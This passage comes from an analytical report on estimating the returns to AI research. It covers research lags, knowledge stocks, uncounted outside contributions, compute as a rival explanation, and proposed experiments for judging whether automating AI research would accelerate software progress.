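| Companies' own research | Statistical study of companies | 4 to 6 years on average |
| Basic research and science used by industry | Best fit to productivity data | 10 to 30 years |
| US public agricultural research | Best fit to productivity data | Peak at about 24 years, effects for 35 to 50 |

Some of the difference arises because the project records stop at the first revenue, while the productivity studies also include the time that customers and other companies take to adopt an innovation.

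**Knowledge stocks** are a simpler alternative to estimating every weight. The analyst adds each year's research spending to a running total and writes off a fixed share δ of the old total:

K(t) = (1 − δ) K(t − 1) + R(t)

Most studies set the depreciation rate δ at 15%. Hall and colleagues show that if annual spending R grows at a constant rate g, the research stock is approximately R/(g + δ). With g at 5%, the stock is about 5 times annual spending if δ is 15% and 3.3 times if δ is 25%. In both cases the stock is a constant multiple of spending, so the estimated effect of a 1% rise in research is the same. Several studies have tried rates from about 8% to 25% and found little difference, which also means that the data contain little information about δ.

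Direct estimates of δ conflict. Pakes and Schankerman used patent renewals from the 1930s in four European countries, where owners had to pay a yearly fee to keep a patent. An owner should stop paying once the patent earns less than the fee, so the rate at which owners let patents lapse indicates how fast the earnings decline. Pakes and Schankerman estimated a decline of 25% a year, with a 95% interval of 18% to 36%. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, used two methods on the same US manufacturing firms. The method based on production gave rates near zero, while the method based on stock-market values gave 20% to 40%.

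These rates measure how quickly a company loses the profit from an idea, for example because competitors copy it. A training method that every AI company has copied no longer gives its inventor an advantage, but it still saves just as much compute. A depreciation rate based on profits is therefore not a good reason to change the assumption in the law of motion that efficiency never decays.

Alston and colleagues have a more basic objection to the usual knowledge stock, which is that it gives research its largest effect in the year of the spending. With δ at 15%, the effect is less than half as large five years later, when many projects have yet to produce anything useful. A new crop variety typically takes five to ten years to develop, and farmers then adopt it gradually.

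Alston and colleagues tested longer lags using US agricultural productivity from 1949 to 2002 and public research spending since 1890. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) also prefer a 50-year lag for US agriculture and reject the lag models standard in studies of industry and economic growth.

AI software probably has much shorter lags than agriculture. Farmers have to learn about a new variety and check that it suits their soil and climate, whereas an AI company can use a new method in its next training run. The agricultural studies are still a useful warning, because the lags economists assumed depended partly on how much data they had. According to Alston and colleagues, the earliest studies had short data series and used very short lags, and until fairly recently most studies used lags of less than 20 years.

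### Why a short AI series cannot reveal the lag

Even without noise, a single unknown lag raises the minimum number of efficiency readings needed from four to five. Giving each of the past several years a separate weight raises it much further, and AI's record is too short and noisy to estimate those weights.

Past values of research effort are also too closely correlated for their effects to be separated easily. In US company data, Hall and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithm of a firm's research spending in one year and the next. Under the collinearity formula given earlier, a correlation that high makes the standard errors about seven times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. Hall and colleagues conclude that estimating more than one effect of research spending is futile. Griliches reached a similar conclusion about industry data, even if about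 20 years of figures became available for each of about 20 industries.

A sharp change in effort would help, but even then a lag can look much like low values of λ and β. In the earlier example, a tenfold jump in effort makes efficiency three years later 4.7 times what it would otherwise have been if both exponents are 0.4 and there is no lag. The figure is 5.5 times if both exponents are 1 and the lag is two years. Frequent, accurate measurements could distinguish the two cases, because only in the second does efficiency take two years to respond, but a few benchmark scores with wide error bars probably could not.

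Griliches recommended choosing the shape of the lag from prior knowledge instead of trying to estimate it from the data.

### What project records could settle

AI companies could measure the lag directly. For each method in a released model, their records might show when work began, how much staff time and experimental compute went into it each month, and when it entered the main training run. An analyst could average the delays, weighted by effort, to get a value for L, then shift the effort series by L years and estimate the other parameters as before.

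The records should include failed projects. Pakes and Schankerman note that one of their two sources covered only significant innovations, which tend to take longer than ordinary ones. Leaving out failures also leaves out research the company paid for.

Knowing the lag would not separate λ from β if effort and efficiency still rose together. During a surge in effort, researchers would also need to know the lag quite precisely. Suppose that in the example of the 2020 surge, efficiency rose by 2.4 log units in four years and had fully caught up with the faster growth of effort. The corrected ratio would be 0.75 with a one-year lag, 1.0 with two years and 1.5 with three. If records narrowed the lag only to between one and three years, researchers could not tell whether automated research would speed up or slow down.

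Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct these dates, because leading AI companies have become more secretive. For example, OpenAI disclosed neither the size nor the training compute of GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023. If outsiders learn about an improvement a year later than they used to, the observed lag is a year longer, even though the research takes no longer to produce results.

A constant reporting delay does not bias estimates of r in balanced growth, but a lengthening delay makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose the delay grows from one year to two over three calendar years. Outsiders see two years of progress in those three years, so a true r of 1.2 looks like 0.8.

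Secrecy can also make adoption look too fast if analysts date an idea by its publication. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a reasoning model. An analyst who treated that account as the origin of the method would calculate a negative lag for OpenAI.

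## Contributions from outside machine learning

Even complete records from an AI company such as Anthropic, including its headcount, would leave out much of the research behind its progress, because people outside the company did it. Its staff rely on other people's mathematics, on compilers (programs that turn code into instructions for a chip) and on methods that rival companies published. The transformer came from Google, and PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that many laboratories use to build models, came from Facebook. Chip designers also contribute, since lower-precision arithmetic speeds up training only on chips that support it.

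Epoch AI gives its estimate for the chess engine Stockfish more weight than its other software estimates because the data are better, but this estimate also omits outside research. The type of neural network behind Stockfish's 2020 jump came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Yu Nasu introduced it there in 2018. The estimate measures research effort by the number of tests, which includes none of the original shogi work.

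### The price of light

The economists Bloom, Jones and their co-authors dropped a case study of lighting because they could not measure the research effort behind it. For their study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, they had wanted to use William Nordhaus's long series for the price of light, which would have been a good measure of progress. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, they explain that light became cheaper partly because of better electric generators and partly because of compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and that they "simply did not know how to construct a research series" that covered all of this work.

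They dropped other cases for the same reason and reported the ones they were most confident in. The published values of r for older fields therefore come from technologies whose research is unusually easy to count. AI software may be more like lighting than corn in this respect, which is another reason to be cautious about applying those values to AI.

### Counting authors by subject

Erdil and colleagues took their author counts for four kinds of software from OpenAlex, a database that labels academic publications by subject. Counting by label is practical, but it misses compiler engineers and anyone at a company who does not publish. It may also include people who only apply existing methods, such as doctors who use deep learning to read scans. Erdil and colleagues say their results are sensitive to the choice of labels and that they had too little data to compare the alternatives in a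 more principled way.

A narrow label also makes a young field appear to grow very fast. Suppose 100 people work on deep learning for images, within a wider field of 10,000 vision researchers. If 900 of the others switch to deep learning, the number of deep learning researchers rises tenfold while the number of vision researchers stays the same. Work on deep learning does increase, but the researchers who switched were already producing ideas about vision that deep learning could use.

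The choice between a narrow and a broad count has had large effects in older fields. For crops, Bloom and colleagues made one count of research on breeding and genetic modification alone, and a second that added research on protecting crops, such as herbicides and pesticides. The values of r below assume λ = 1:

| Crop, 1969–2009 | Growth of effort, narrow count | Implied r | Growth of effort, broad count | Implied r |
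|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 7.8% a year | 0.14 | 4.2% a year | 0.22 |
| Soybeans | 7.9% | 0.16 | 5.0% | 0.26 |
| Wheat | 4.5% | 0.15 | 1.7% | 0.27 |
| Cotton | 5.9% | 0.40 | 1.3% | None (β is negative) |

With the broad count, research productivity for cotton rises instead of falling. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting publications with a given subject heading, much as Erdil and colleagues did for software. Between 1975 and 2006, publications on cancer rose 3.5-fold, but those reporting clinical trials rose 14-fold.

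A narrower count of research effort does not always grow faster than a broader one. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues tried weighting each company's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. At Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010 as the company moved into other work. With this weighting, research effort across the industry rose only 8-fold between 1971 and 2014, compared with 18-fold in the main estimate, and r is about 7.3 instead of 5.1. Counting only Intel, with the same weighting, gives a 347-fold rise and an r of 2.6. But Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth is a poor measure of the effort behind the whole industry's progress.

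### The size of the bias

Suppose effective research effort is a weighted mix of work by insiders, whom the analyst counts, and outsiders, whom the analyst leaves out:

I = I_in^s × I_out^(1−s)

Here s is the weight on insiders, a different quantity from the s used earlier for the gain from AI tools. If insiders do 1% more research and outsiders do the same as before, effective effort rises by s%. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the growth rate of effort:

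g_I = s g_in + (1 − s) g_out

Suppose efficiency grows at 0.5 a year, the number of insiders grows at 0.6 and outside effort grows at 0.1, with equal weight on insiders and outside effort. An analyst who counts only insiders gets a ratio of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The mix of the two grows at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, so the true ratio is 0.5/0.35, or 1.43. Counting only insiders therefore puts the estimate below the threshold when the true ratio is above it.

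More generally, the narrow ratio equals

r × [s + (1 − s) g_out/g_in]

If outside effort grows more slowly than inside effort, the term in brackets is below 1 and the narrow count understates r. If both grow at the same rate, there is no bias, whatever the value of s.

The bias therefore depends on who the outsiders are. For a single AI company, many outsiders work at other AI companies that are expanding about as fast, so leaving them out may hardly change the ratio. For machine learning as a whole, the outsiders are mathematicians, compiler writers and chip designers, whose numbers have probably grown much more slowly. If these outsiders had half the weight in computer vision and their effort grew at 0.1 a year, the ratio would be 2.5 instead of 1.4.

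Fitting the law of motion to the whole series does not remove the error. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.35, which gives the true r of 1.43 in the example. If outside effort grows steadily, a fit that uses only insiders will estimate λ at 0.25, because insiders have half the weight, and β at 0.30, because steady help from outsiders hides some of the slowdown. The resulting r is again 0.83.

Lags complicate the choice of g_out. Basic research can take 10 to 30 years to affect industry, so the relevant growth rate for mathematics may be the rate from the 1990s or earlier.

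### When AI replaces only the insiders

A higher r does not necessarily make acceleration more likely. The usual threshold of 1 assumes that AI does all the research, including the outsiders' share. If AI replaces only the insiders, I_in rises in proportion to A while I_out stays constant. The law of motion then becomes a constant times A^(sλ − β), so progress speeds up only if s × r is greater than 1.

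In the example, s × r is 0.5 × 1.43, or 0.71, so progress would slow down even though r is well above 1. If outside effort kept growing at 0.1 a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at 0.25 a year, half its earlier rate. Progress would accelerate only if AI supplied at least 70% of effective effort by weight, which would require it to also replace two-fifths of the outsiders' contribution.

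An AI system that can improve training methods might also do outside work that requires no laboratory, such as writing compilers and proving theorems. Designing a new chip is also partly software work, but the design brings no benefit until a factory makes the chip, and the feedback loop considered here assumes a fixed stock of chips.

The weighted mix also assumes that insiders can never fully replace outsiders. If their work were interchangeable, effective effort would be a sum, and the weight on insiders would rise as their numbers grew. With equal starting shares and the growth rates above, insiders would account for 88% of the total after four years. The outsiders' contribution would eventually become negligible, and the threshold for r would return to 1. The real case probably lies between these two, since an AI company can write its own compiler but would struggle to reproduce a century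 of mathematics.

When outside effort is growing more slowly than inside effort, the narrow ratio therefore underestimates r. But it overestimates s × r, the part that automated insiders can act on, because it includes progress that outsiders helped to produce.

Bloom and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend their results for computer chips. If materials scientists in another industry have an idea that improves chips, research productivity in the chip industry looks higher than it is. Such help could explain the decline they found only if there was more of it in the 1970s than later, and they know of no evidence for this. The argument supports their claim that productivity fell, but it does not give the size of r.

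### Measuring what firms learn from each other

Economists estimate the effect of outside research by asking how similar two firms' technologies are. In the usual method, which Adam Jaffe introduced in 1986, the analyst lists the share of each firm's patents in every technology class. The closeness of two firms i and j is

closeness = Σ f_i f_j / √(Σ f_i² × Σ f_j²)

where f_i and f_j are the two firms' shares in a class, and each sum runs over all classes. Closeness is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the firms have no class in common. Suppose one company has 80% of its patents in machine learning and 20% in chip design, and another has the reverse. Their closeness is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47.

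The analyst then multiplies every other firm's research by its closeness and adds up the results to get a pool of outside research. In this example, $10 billion of research by the second company would add $4.7 billion to the first company's pool. A regression of the first company's output on its own research and on the pool estimates the effect of each. If a 1% rise in its own research raised output by 0.04% and a 1% rise in the pool raised it by 0.06%, s would be 0.4.

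A well-known application is the 2013 study by Bloom and colleagues, which used tax incentives as an instrument and introduced a new version of the closeness measure that treats related technology classes as partly overlapping. Firms gained more from each other's technology than they lost from rivals taking their business. Smaller firms produced less benefit for others because they worked more in technological niches.

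The study's total return is at least twice the private return, which gives a very rough upper limit on s. If all firms were alike and learned as much from others as others learned from them, each firm's own research would account for at most half of its progress, and s would be at most 0.5. The limit is rough partly because private returns include sales taken from rivals. The estimate also describes US firms in general, and it treats a single firm, rather than a whole field, as the insiders.

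### Could data on AI supply the weight?

Patents are a poor measure of AI research because companies often publish their methods or keep them secret instead. Erdil and colleagues add that changes in the law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. If patents were used to measure effort, such a change would make progress look insensitive to effort and lower the estimate of λ. Closeness also measures only how much two firms could learn from each other. Two AI companies working on the same problems learn little from each other if both keep their results secret.

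**Citations** would cover more of the published work. An analyst could estimate 1 − s as the share of references in machine learning papers that go to other fields. But researchers tend to cite close rivals and rarely cite the calculus or the compiler they depend on, so this method would probably overstate s. Leading companies also publish less than they used to.

Code dependencies, the lists of outside packages that a program needs to run, would record some of what citations miss. But they don't measure the weight s, which depends on how much extra work on a package would improve the program. A training program may fail completely without a certain package, even though 1% more work on that package would hardly improve the program.

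Dependency data could be more useful for estimating g_out. Open-source projects keep public records of who changed the code and when, so an analyst could track the number of contributors to the packages that AI developers use.

In principle, a regression could estimate s directly, with inside and outside effort as separate variables. But both have risen steadily, so their effects would be hard to separate, for the same reason that λ is hard to separate from β. A successful estimate would need data from a period when one kind of effort grew and the other did not.

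METR's classification of ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that outsiders contributed most of the early progress. Counting ideas does not directly give a weight, because adapting a borrowed idea takes work. But tracing ideas in the same way inside an AI company would at least show whether s is nearer to 0.2 or 0.8.

### Bounds when the weight is unknown

The growth rates alone put limits on r. A weighted average must lie between its two components, so r lies between g_A/g_in and g_A/g_out. With the growth rates from the example:

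| Weight on insiders (s) | r | Part that automated insiders can act on (s × r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The range for r is too wide to be useful by itself. An analyst who is confident that insiders have at least half the weight can narrow it to between 0.83 and 1.43, but the narrower range still includes the threshold.

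The more informative limit is on s × r, which can't exceed the narrow ratio as long as outside effort has not been shrinking. So if the narrow ratio is below 1, automating the insiders alone would not speed up progress, whatever the value of s. This conclusion assumes balanced growth and the weighted mix described above.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues' ratio is exactly 1, because efficiency and effort both triple every year. If outside effort has grown at 0.1 a year and has half the weight, r is 1.8 but s × r is only 0.92. Any other weight between 0 and 1 also puts r above the threshold and s × r below it, so on these figures, whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on whether AI also took over the outsiders' work. In computer vision, where the narrow ratio is about 1.44, automating only the insiders' work would be enough to accelerate progress if the insiders'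 weight were above about 0.26.

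## Growth in compute as a rival explanation

A count of AI researchers leaves out their computers and their outside helpers. Analysts can mistake growth in training compute for better algorithms, and can credit researchers with gains that came from growth in experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%.

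Both kinds of growth are a problem for forecasts of automated research. These forecasts usually estimate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, but nearly all the data come from years when the stock was growing fast. Tadepalli leaves shortages of training and experimental compute out of his model, so his conditions for acceleration cover only the replacement of human researchers by AI.

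### Efficiency as a residual

When analysts calculate efficiency as A = C/T, they attribute to algorithms any growth in capability C that exceeds the percentage growth in training compute T. This works if a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If its advantage grows with scale, measured A rises whenever a company trains a bigger model, even if nobody has discovered anything new.

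Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested how large this effect has been in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component of a system to see how much it contributed. They varied five components of a small transformer:

- the activation function, a simple non-linear step inside each layer
- the method of encoding word order
- normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network
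- the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training
- the optimiser, the rule for making those adjustments

Most of these changes saved less than half of the compute. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

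Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They measured how far each model's error exceeded an estimate of the lowest error any model could reach. This excess fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for modern transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

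In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error level to 29-fold at a lower one. Reversing four of the later improvements barely changed the slope, so those improvements help about equally at any scale.

### How much progress depended on scale

The fitted curves, extrapolated to the compute of 2023, give a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and training data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefits of both grow with compute. For training runs of only 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, or roughly 1.3-fold a year.

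If research effort triples every year, r is about 0.68 at the 2023 frontier and about 0.25 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues quote somewhat higher rates from the same research, 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale, which give the values of 0.83 and 0.37 calculated earlier. All four values are below 1, but they cover only pretraining.

The estimate for 2023 is very uncertain because it extends the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, which used roughly 10^17 operations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, but report that changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, gives a range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better tuning of LSTMs, which have had far less attention at this scale than transformers, could also narrow the gap. The finding that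 the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because it appears within the range they measured.

The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design and changes nothing else. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not grow when compared with ordinary transformers, because that advantage stays at twofold. If effort triples every year, r would be 0.44 with the LSTM baseline and zero with the transformer baseline.

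Research deserves some of the credit for gains that depend on scale. Researchers had to invent the transformer before larger training runs could use it, and without those runs the invention would have been worth less. Calculating a residual cannot divide a joint effect like this between research and compute.

### What happens if compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues show what is at stake by comparing the usual equation, C = A × T, with a deliberately extreme alternative:

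C = min(A, T) × T

Here the benefit of better algorithms stops once A exceeds T, because there is too little compute to exploit them. The table shows both predictions when compute stays at 100 units:

| Quality of algorithms (A) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

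Past data may not reveal the limit. Suppose algorithms have always been ahead of compute, so that C = T². An analyst who divides C by T gets T, and concludes that efficiency has grown as fast as compute. If compute quadrupled every year while research effort tripled, the analyst would report an r of 1.26 and forecast acceleration, even though capability would stop rising as soon as compute did.

The same problem affects estimates of how much efficiency raises capability. Under C = T², 1% more compute raises capability by 2%, but 1% more efficiency has no effect. Cunningham and colleagues assume the two effects are equal when they test whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They acknowledge that the assumption would fail if algorithms favour large scales.

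The extreme equation probably goes too far, since transformers beat LSTMs even in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another reading of the evidence, in which researchers found algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing. Economists call this directed technical change. If compute had been scarce, researchers would have had little reason to look for methods that needed more of it, and no way to check whether such methods worked. With a fixed stock of chips, human or AI researchers might look for ways to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

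The NanoGPT speedrun gives this argument some support because its contestants made large gains on fixed hardware, although they borrowed many of the early ideas. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method with large benefits at scale may look unremarkable in a small test. A company without spare compute might therefore discard a method as important as the transformer.

Forethought thinks the importance of these algorithms is only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress, and could support arguments for or against a software-driven acceleration. That seems fair, because nobody has a long record of well-funded researchers working with constant compute.

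### Experimental compute as a missing input

A perfect measure of efficiency would not remove the second problem. Suppose that progress depends on both researchers, L, and experimental compute, E:

log g_A = log θ + a log L + b log E − β log A

The exponents a and b measure how much the rate of progress rises when each input rises by 1%. If an analyst leaves out E, the regression gives researchers some of the credit for compute:

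estimated a = a + b × d

Here d is the percentage by which experimental compute tends to be higher when the number of researchers is 1% higher, at a given level of efficiency. This is the standard formula for omitted-variable bias. The bias is zero only if compute has no effect or d is zero.

For example, suppose the true exponents are 0.3 for researchers and 0.6 for compute. Suppose also that staff grows at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and compute at 1.3, and the analyst already knows β. Then d is 1.3/0.85, or 1.53, and the estimated exponent for researchers is 0.3 + 0.6 × 1.53 = 1.22, about four times the true value.

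The inflated exponent would still predict progress well as long as compute kept growing 1.53 times as fast as staff, but not if AI systems multiplied the number of researchers while the number of chips stayed the same. If efficiency grows steadily at 1.1 a year, β must be 0.94. The analyst would calculate returns to researchers of 1.29 (1.22/0.94) and expect each doubling of efficiency to speed up progress by 21%. The true returns are 0.32 (0.3/0.94), so each doubling would slow progress by 36%.

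### Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for compute

Ho and Whitfill used these growth rates for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They estimated the weight on compute from the company's 2024 budget, which included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute is 59% of the two combined. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a wider range of research spending, raises the figure to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the average, 67%.

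The r of 0.96 reported earlier uses this weight, but it is the return to increasing researchers and compute together. If AI supplies unlimited researchers but no chips, only the researchers' share of effort can grow. Under the weighted mix used here, the relevant figure is r multiplied by one minus compute's weight:

0.96 × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.32

Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts the central ones below 1. The 59% and 75% weights would instead mean dividing by between 2.4 and 4. Dividing by three lowers Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision from 1.44 to 0.48, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.81. For reinforcement learning, the central estimate falls to 0.53, but the interval still reaches 1.2.

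The adjustment for compute has the same form as the one for outside researchers. But compute has grown faster than staff, so leaving it out makes r too high instead of too low.

### Can researchers replace compute?

The threefold cut depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. A larger team might choose its experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, but it eventually has to test its ideas, which requires compute.

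Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r times the researchers' weight above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β below zero |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because with β below zero even a constant team of humans would produce ever faster progress.

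A σ below 1 would still allow a large temporary acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a case in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast as it is today before the shortage of compute stops further gains. The article quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

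Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily research compute and labour can substitute for each other, using 27 yearly observations from four AI companies. They assume that companies minimise costs, and examine how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift towards compute implies that the two are good substitutes. This method does not require a measure of progress.

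Their first model uses the quantity of compute and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use six times as much of it per employee. Their second model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, and gives a σ of −0.10 (0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

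The two models support opposite interpretations of the same history. One uses the price of compute, which fell sharply while compute's share of research spending grew. This suggests that companies were substituting compute for staff. The other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest AI models, which rose relative to wages because those models grew so fast. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as one would expect if they had no good alternative.

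Neither result is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct series for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies that it used nine times as much for research as for training, although the two figures may define research differently. An error in the level of the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

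This assumption is especially damaging to the second model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments never changes. A regression that controls for training compute then has only employee numbers left to explain, so the result provides little evidence about experiments. The employee numbers also include staff outside research, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also warn that causation may run in both directions.

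### When better software makes experiments cheaper

In a later discussion of the study, Whitfill and Wu accepted another objection. Software that lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips may also let it run more experiments on those chips. If so, the price of an experiment has fallen faster than the price of compute. When they assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months, their estimate of σ in the first model fell from well above 1 to 0.89 (0.10).

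However, the corrected equation appears to adjust only the price of compute, not the quantity. If better software lets each chip do more, compute per employee has also grown faster than the raw figures show. In the original data, compute per employee already rose faster than its relative price fell, which is why σ was above 1. Adding the same growth to both the rise in compute and the fall in price should bring the estimate closer to 1 but not below it.

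The objection has a larger effect on the threshold for acceleration. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles too, whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is again an r above 1, and Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut disappears. The table shows intermediate cases, with a weight of two-thirds on compute and σ equal to 1. Progress accelerates if the figure is above 1:

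| Fall in the compute needed per experiment when efficiency doubles | Language models (r = 0.96) | Computer vision (r = 1.44) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| By a factor of √2 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| By half | 0.96 | 1.44 |

Which row applies depends on what the experiments are for. Many experiments are training runs, while AI systems doing research mostly need compute to run existing models, and efficiency may improve at different rates for training and running models. If experiments have to match the size of the largest models, more efficient training brings no benefit when the company uses the saved compute to make those models larger. A company with a fixed stock of chips could stop enlarging its models, but it would learn less from its experiments about methods that work only at greater scale.

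### Why the record cannot separate staff from compute

Adding experimental compute to the regression would remove the omitted-variable bias, but staff and compute have grown together so steadily that their effects are hard to tell apart. With staff growing at 0.85 a year, compute at 1.3 and efficiency at 1.1, every row below produces the same history when β is 0.94:

| Exponent on researchers | Exponent on compute | Returns to researchers alone | Returns to both together |
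|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| 1.22 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The returns to researchers and compute together vary by only about a third, because the two inputs grew at fairly similar rates. The returns to researchers alone vary fourfold and fall on both sides of the threshold. An analyst could therefore have a good estimate of the combined returns and still be unable to forecast what would happen if AI increased only the number of researchers.

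Real growth is less regular than this, but if the logarithms of staff and compute had a correlation of 0.98, the standard errors of their exponents would still be about five times as large as with uncorrelated inputs. The useful observations are those in which one input grows without the other, for example when a company hires during a chip shortage or receives a new data centre without hiring. Such events are rare and often affect progress in other ways, so Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

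## The case for experiments and laboratory records

Ho and Whitfill argue that statistical work on existing data has yielded most of what it can, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. They don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because the law of motion may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues hold a milder version of this view. They would welcome experiments, but they mostly ask for records that AI companies could feasibly publish.

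### Randomly assigning staff and compute

Suppose a company has many research teams working from the same software. It gives each team i a randomly chosen number of staff, L, and amount of experimental compute, E. The law of motion then becomes

log g_i = c + a log L_i + b log E_i + u_i

Here g_i is the team's rate of progress, u_i is luck, and a and b are the exponents on staff and compute. The constant c includes the starting level of efficiency, which is the same for every team. Because a random draw sets the budgets, the company needs no separate instrument.

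If half of n teams receive k times as many staff as the rest, the standard error of a is 2σ/(√n × ln k), where σ is the typical variation in progress between equally funded teams. If σ is 0.5, an experiment that doubles the staff of half the teams needs about 210 teams to bring the standard error down to 0.1. With a tenfold difference in staff, it needs only about 20.

The law of motion puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make progress almost instantaneous. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, since researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If the exponent a turned out to be much smaller for large teams than for small ones, the law could not describe a sudden surge of AI researchers with any constant value of a.

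The experiment would be useful even without a value for β. In balanced growth, the returns to researchers alone are

a/β = g_A / (g_L + (b/a) g_E)

This depends on the experiment only through b/a, the effect of compute relative to that of staff. With the growth rates for OpenAI used earlier (0.85 for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for efficiency), the results are:

| Effect of compute relative to staff (b/a) | Returns to researchers alone |
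|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.32 |

On these figures, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would accelerate progress only if a 1% rise in staff contributed more than five times as much to progress as a 1% rise in compute. Even a rough experiment could probably show whether it does. The calculation assumes that growth is steady and that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need.

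As in comparisons between companies, the experiment will underestimate the effect of extra staff if small teams copy the discoveries of large ones. To limit this copying, the company could stop teams from sharing code during the experiment, but that would slow its research. If expanding every team at once would lead to more duplicated work, the measured effect will be too high to use in a forecast of company-wide growth.

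### Cheaper substitutes

Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to make experiments less expensive. A company can start many copies of an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) from the same point and set each copy's budget exactly.

A company could also use agents to help estimate β, because it can choose which software they start from. Suppose half of the agents receive the current software and the other half receive an older version that is half as efficient. If β is 0.5, agents with the current version should make progress 29% more slowly.

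However, agents may have learned in training how people improved the older version. When METR (2026) started agents from a 2024 record in the NanoGPT speedrun, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 applied later improvements that it had memorized. Memorization makes progress from an old starting point look too easy, which would make the estimate of β too high.

The survey of research managers described earlier would be cheaper still. Suppose a manager expects 20% more progress with twice the researchers, 35% more with twice the compute and 70% more with both. The base-2 logarithms of 1.20, 1.35 and 1.70 give 0.26 for a, 0.43 for b and 0.77 for λ. If the two effects simply multiplied, doubling both inputs would raise progress by 62% (1.20 × 1.35 = 1.62). The manager's higher figure of 70% suggests that each input is worth more when the other is plentiful. But managers may have little experience of such changes,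 and those who want larger budgets have a reason to exaggerate.

### Experiments on the algorithms themselves

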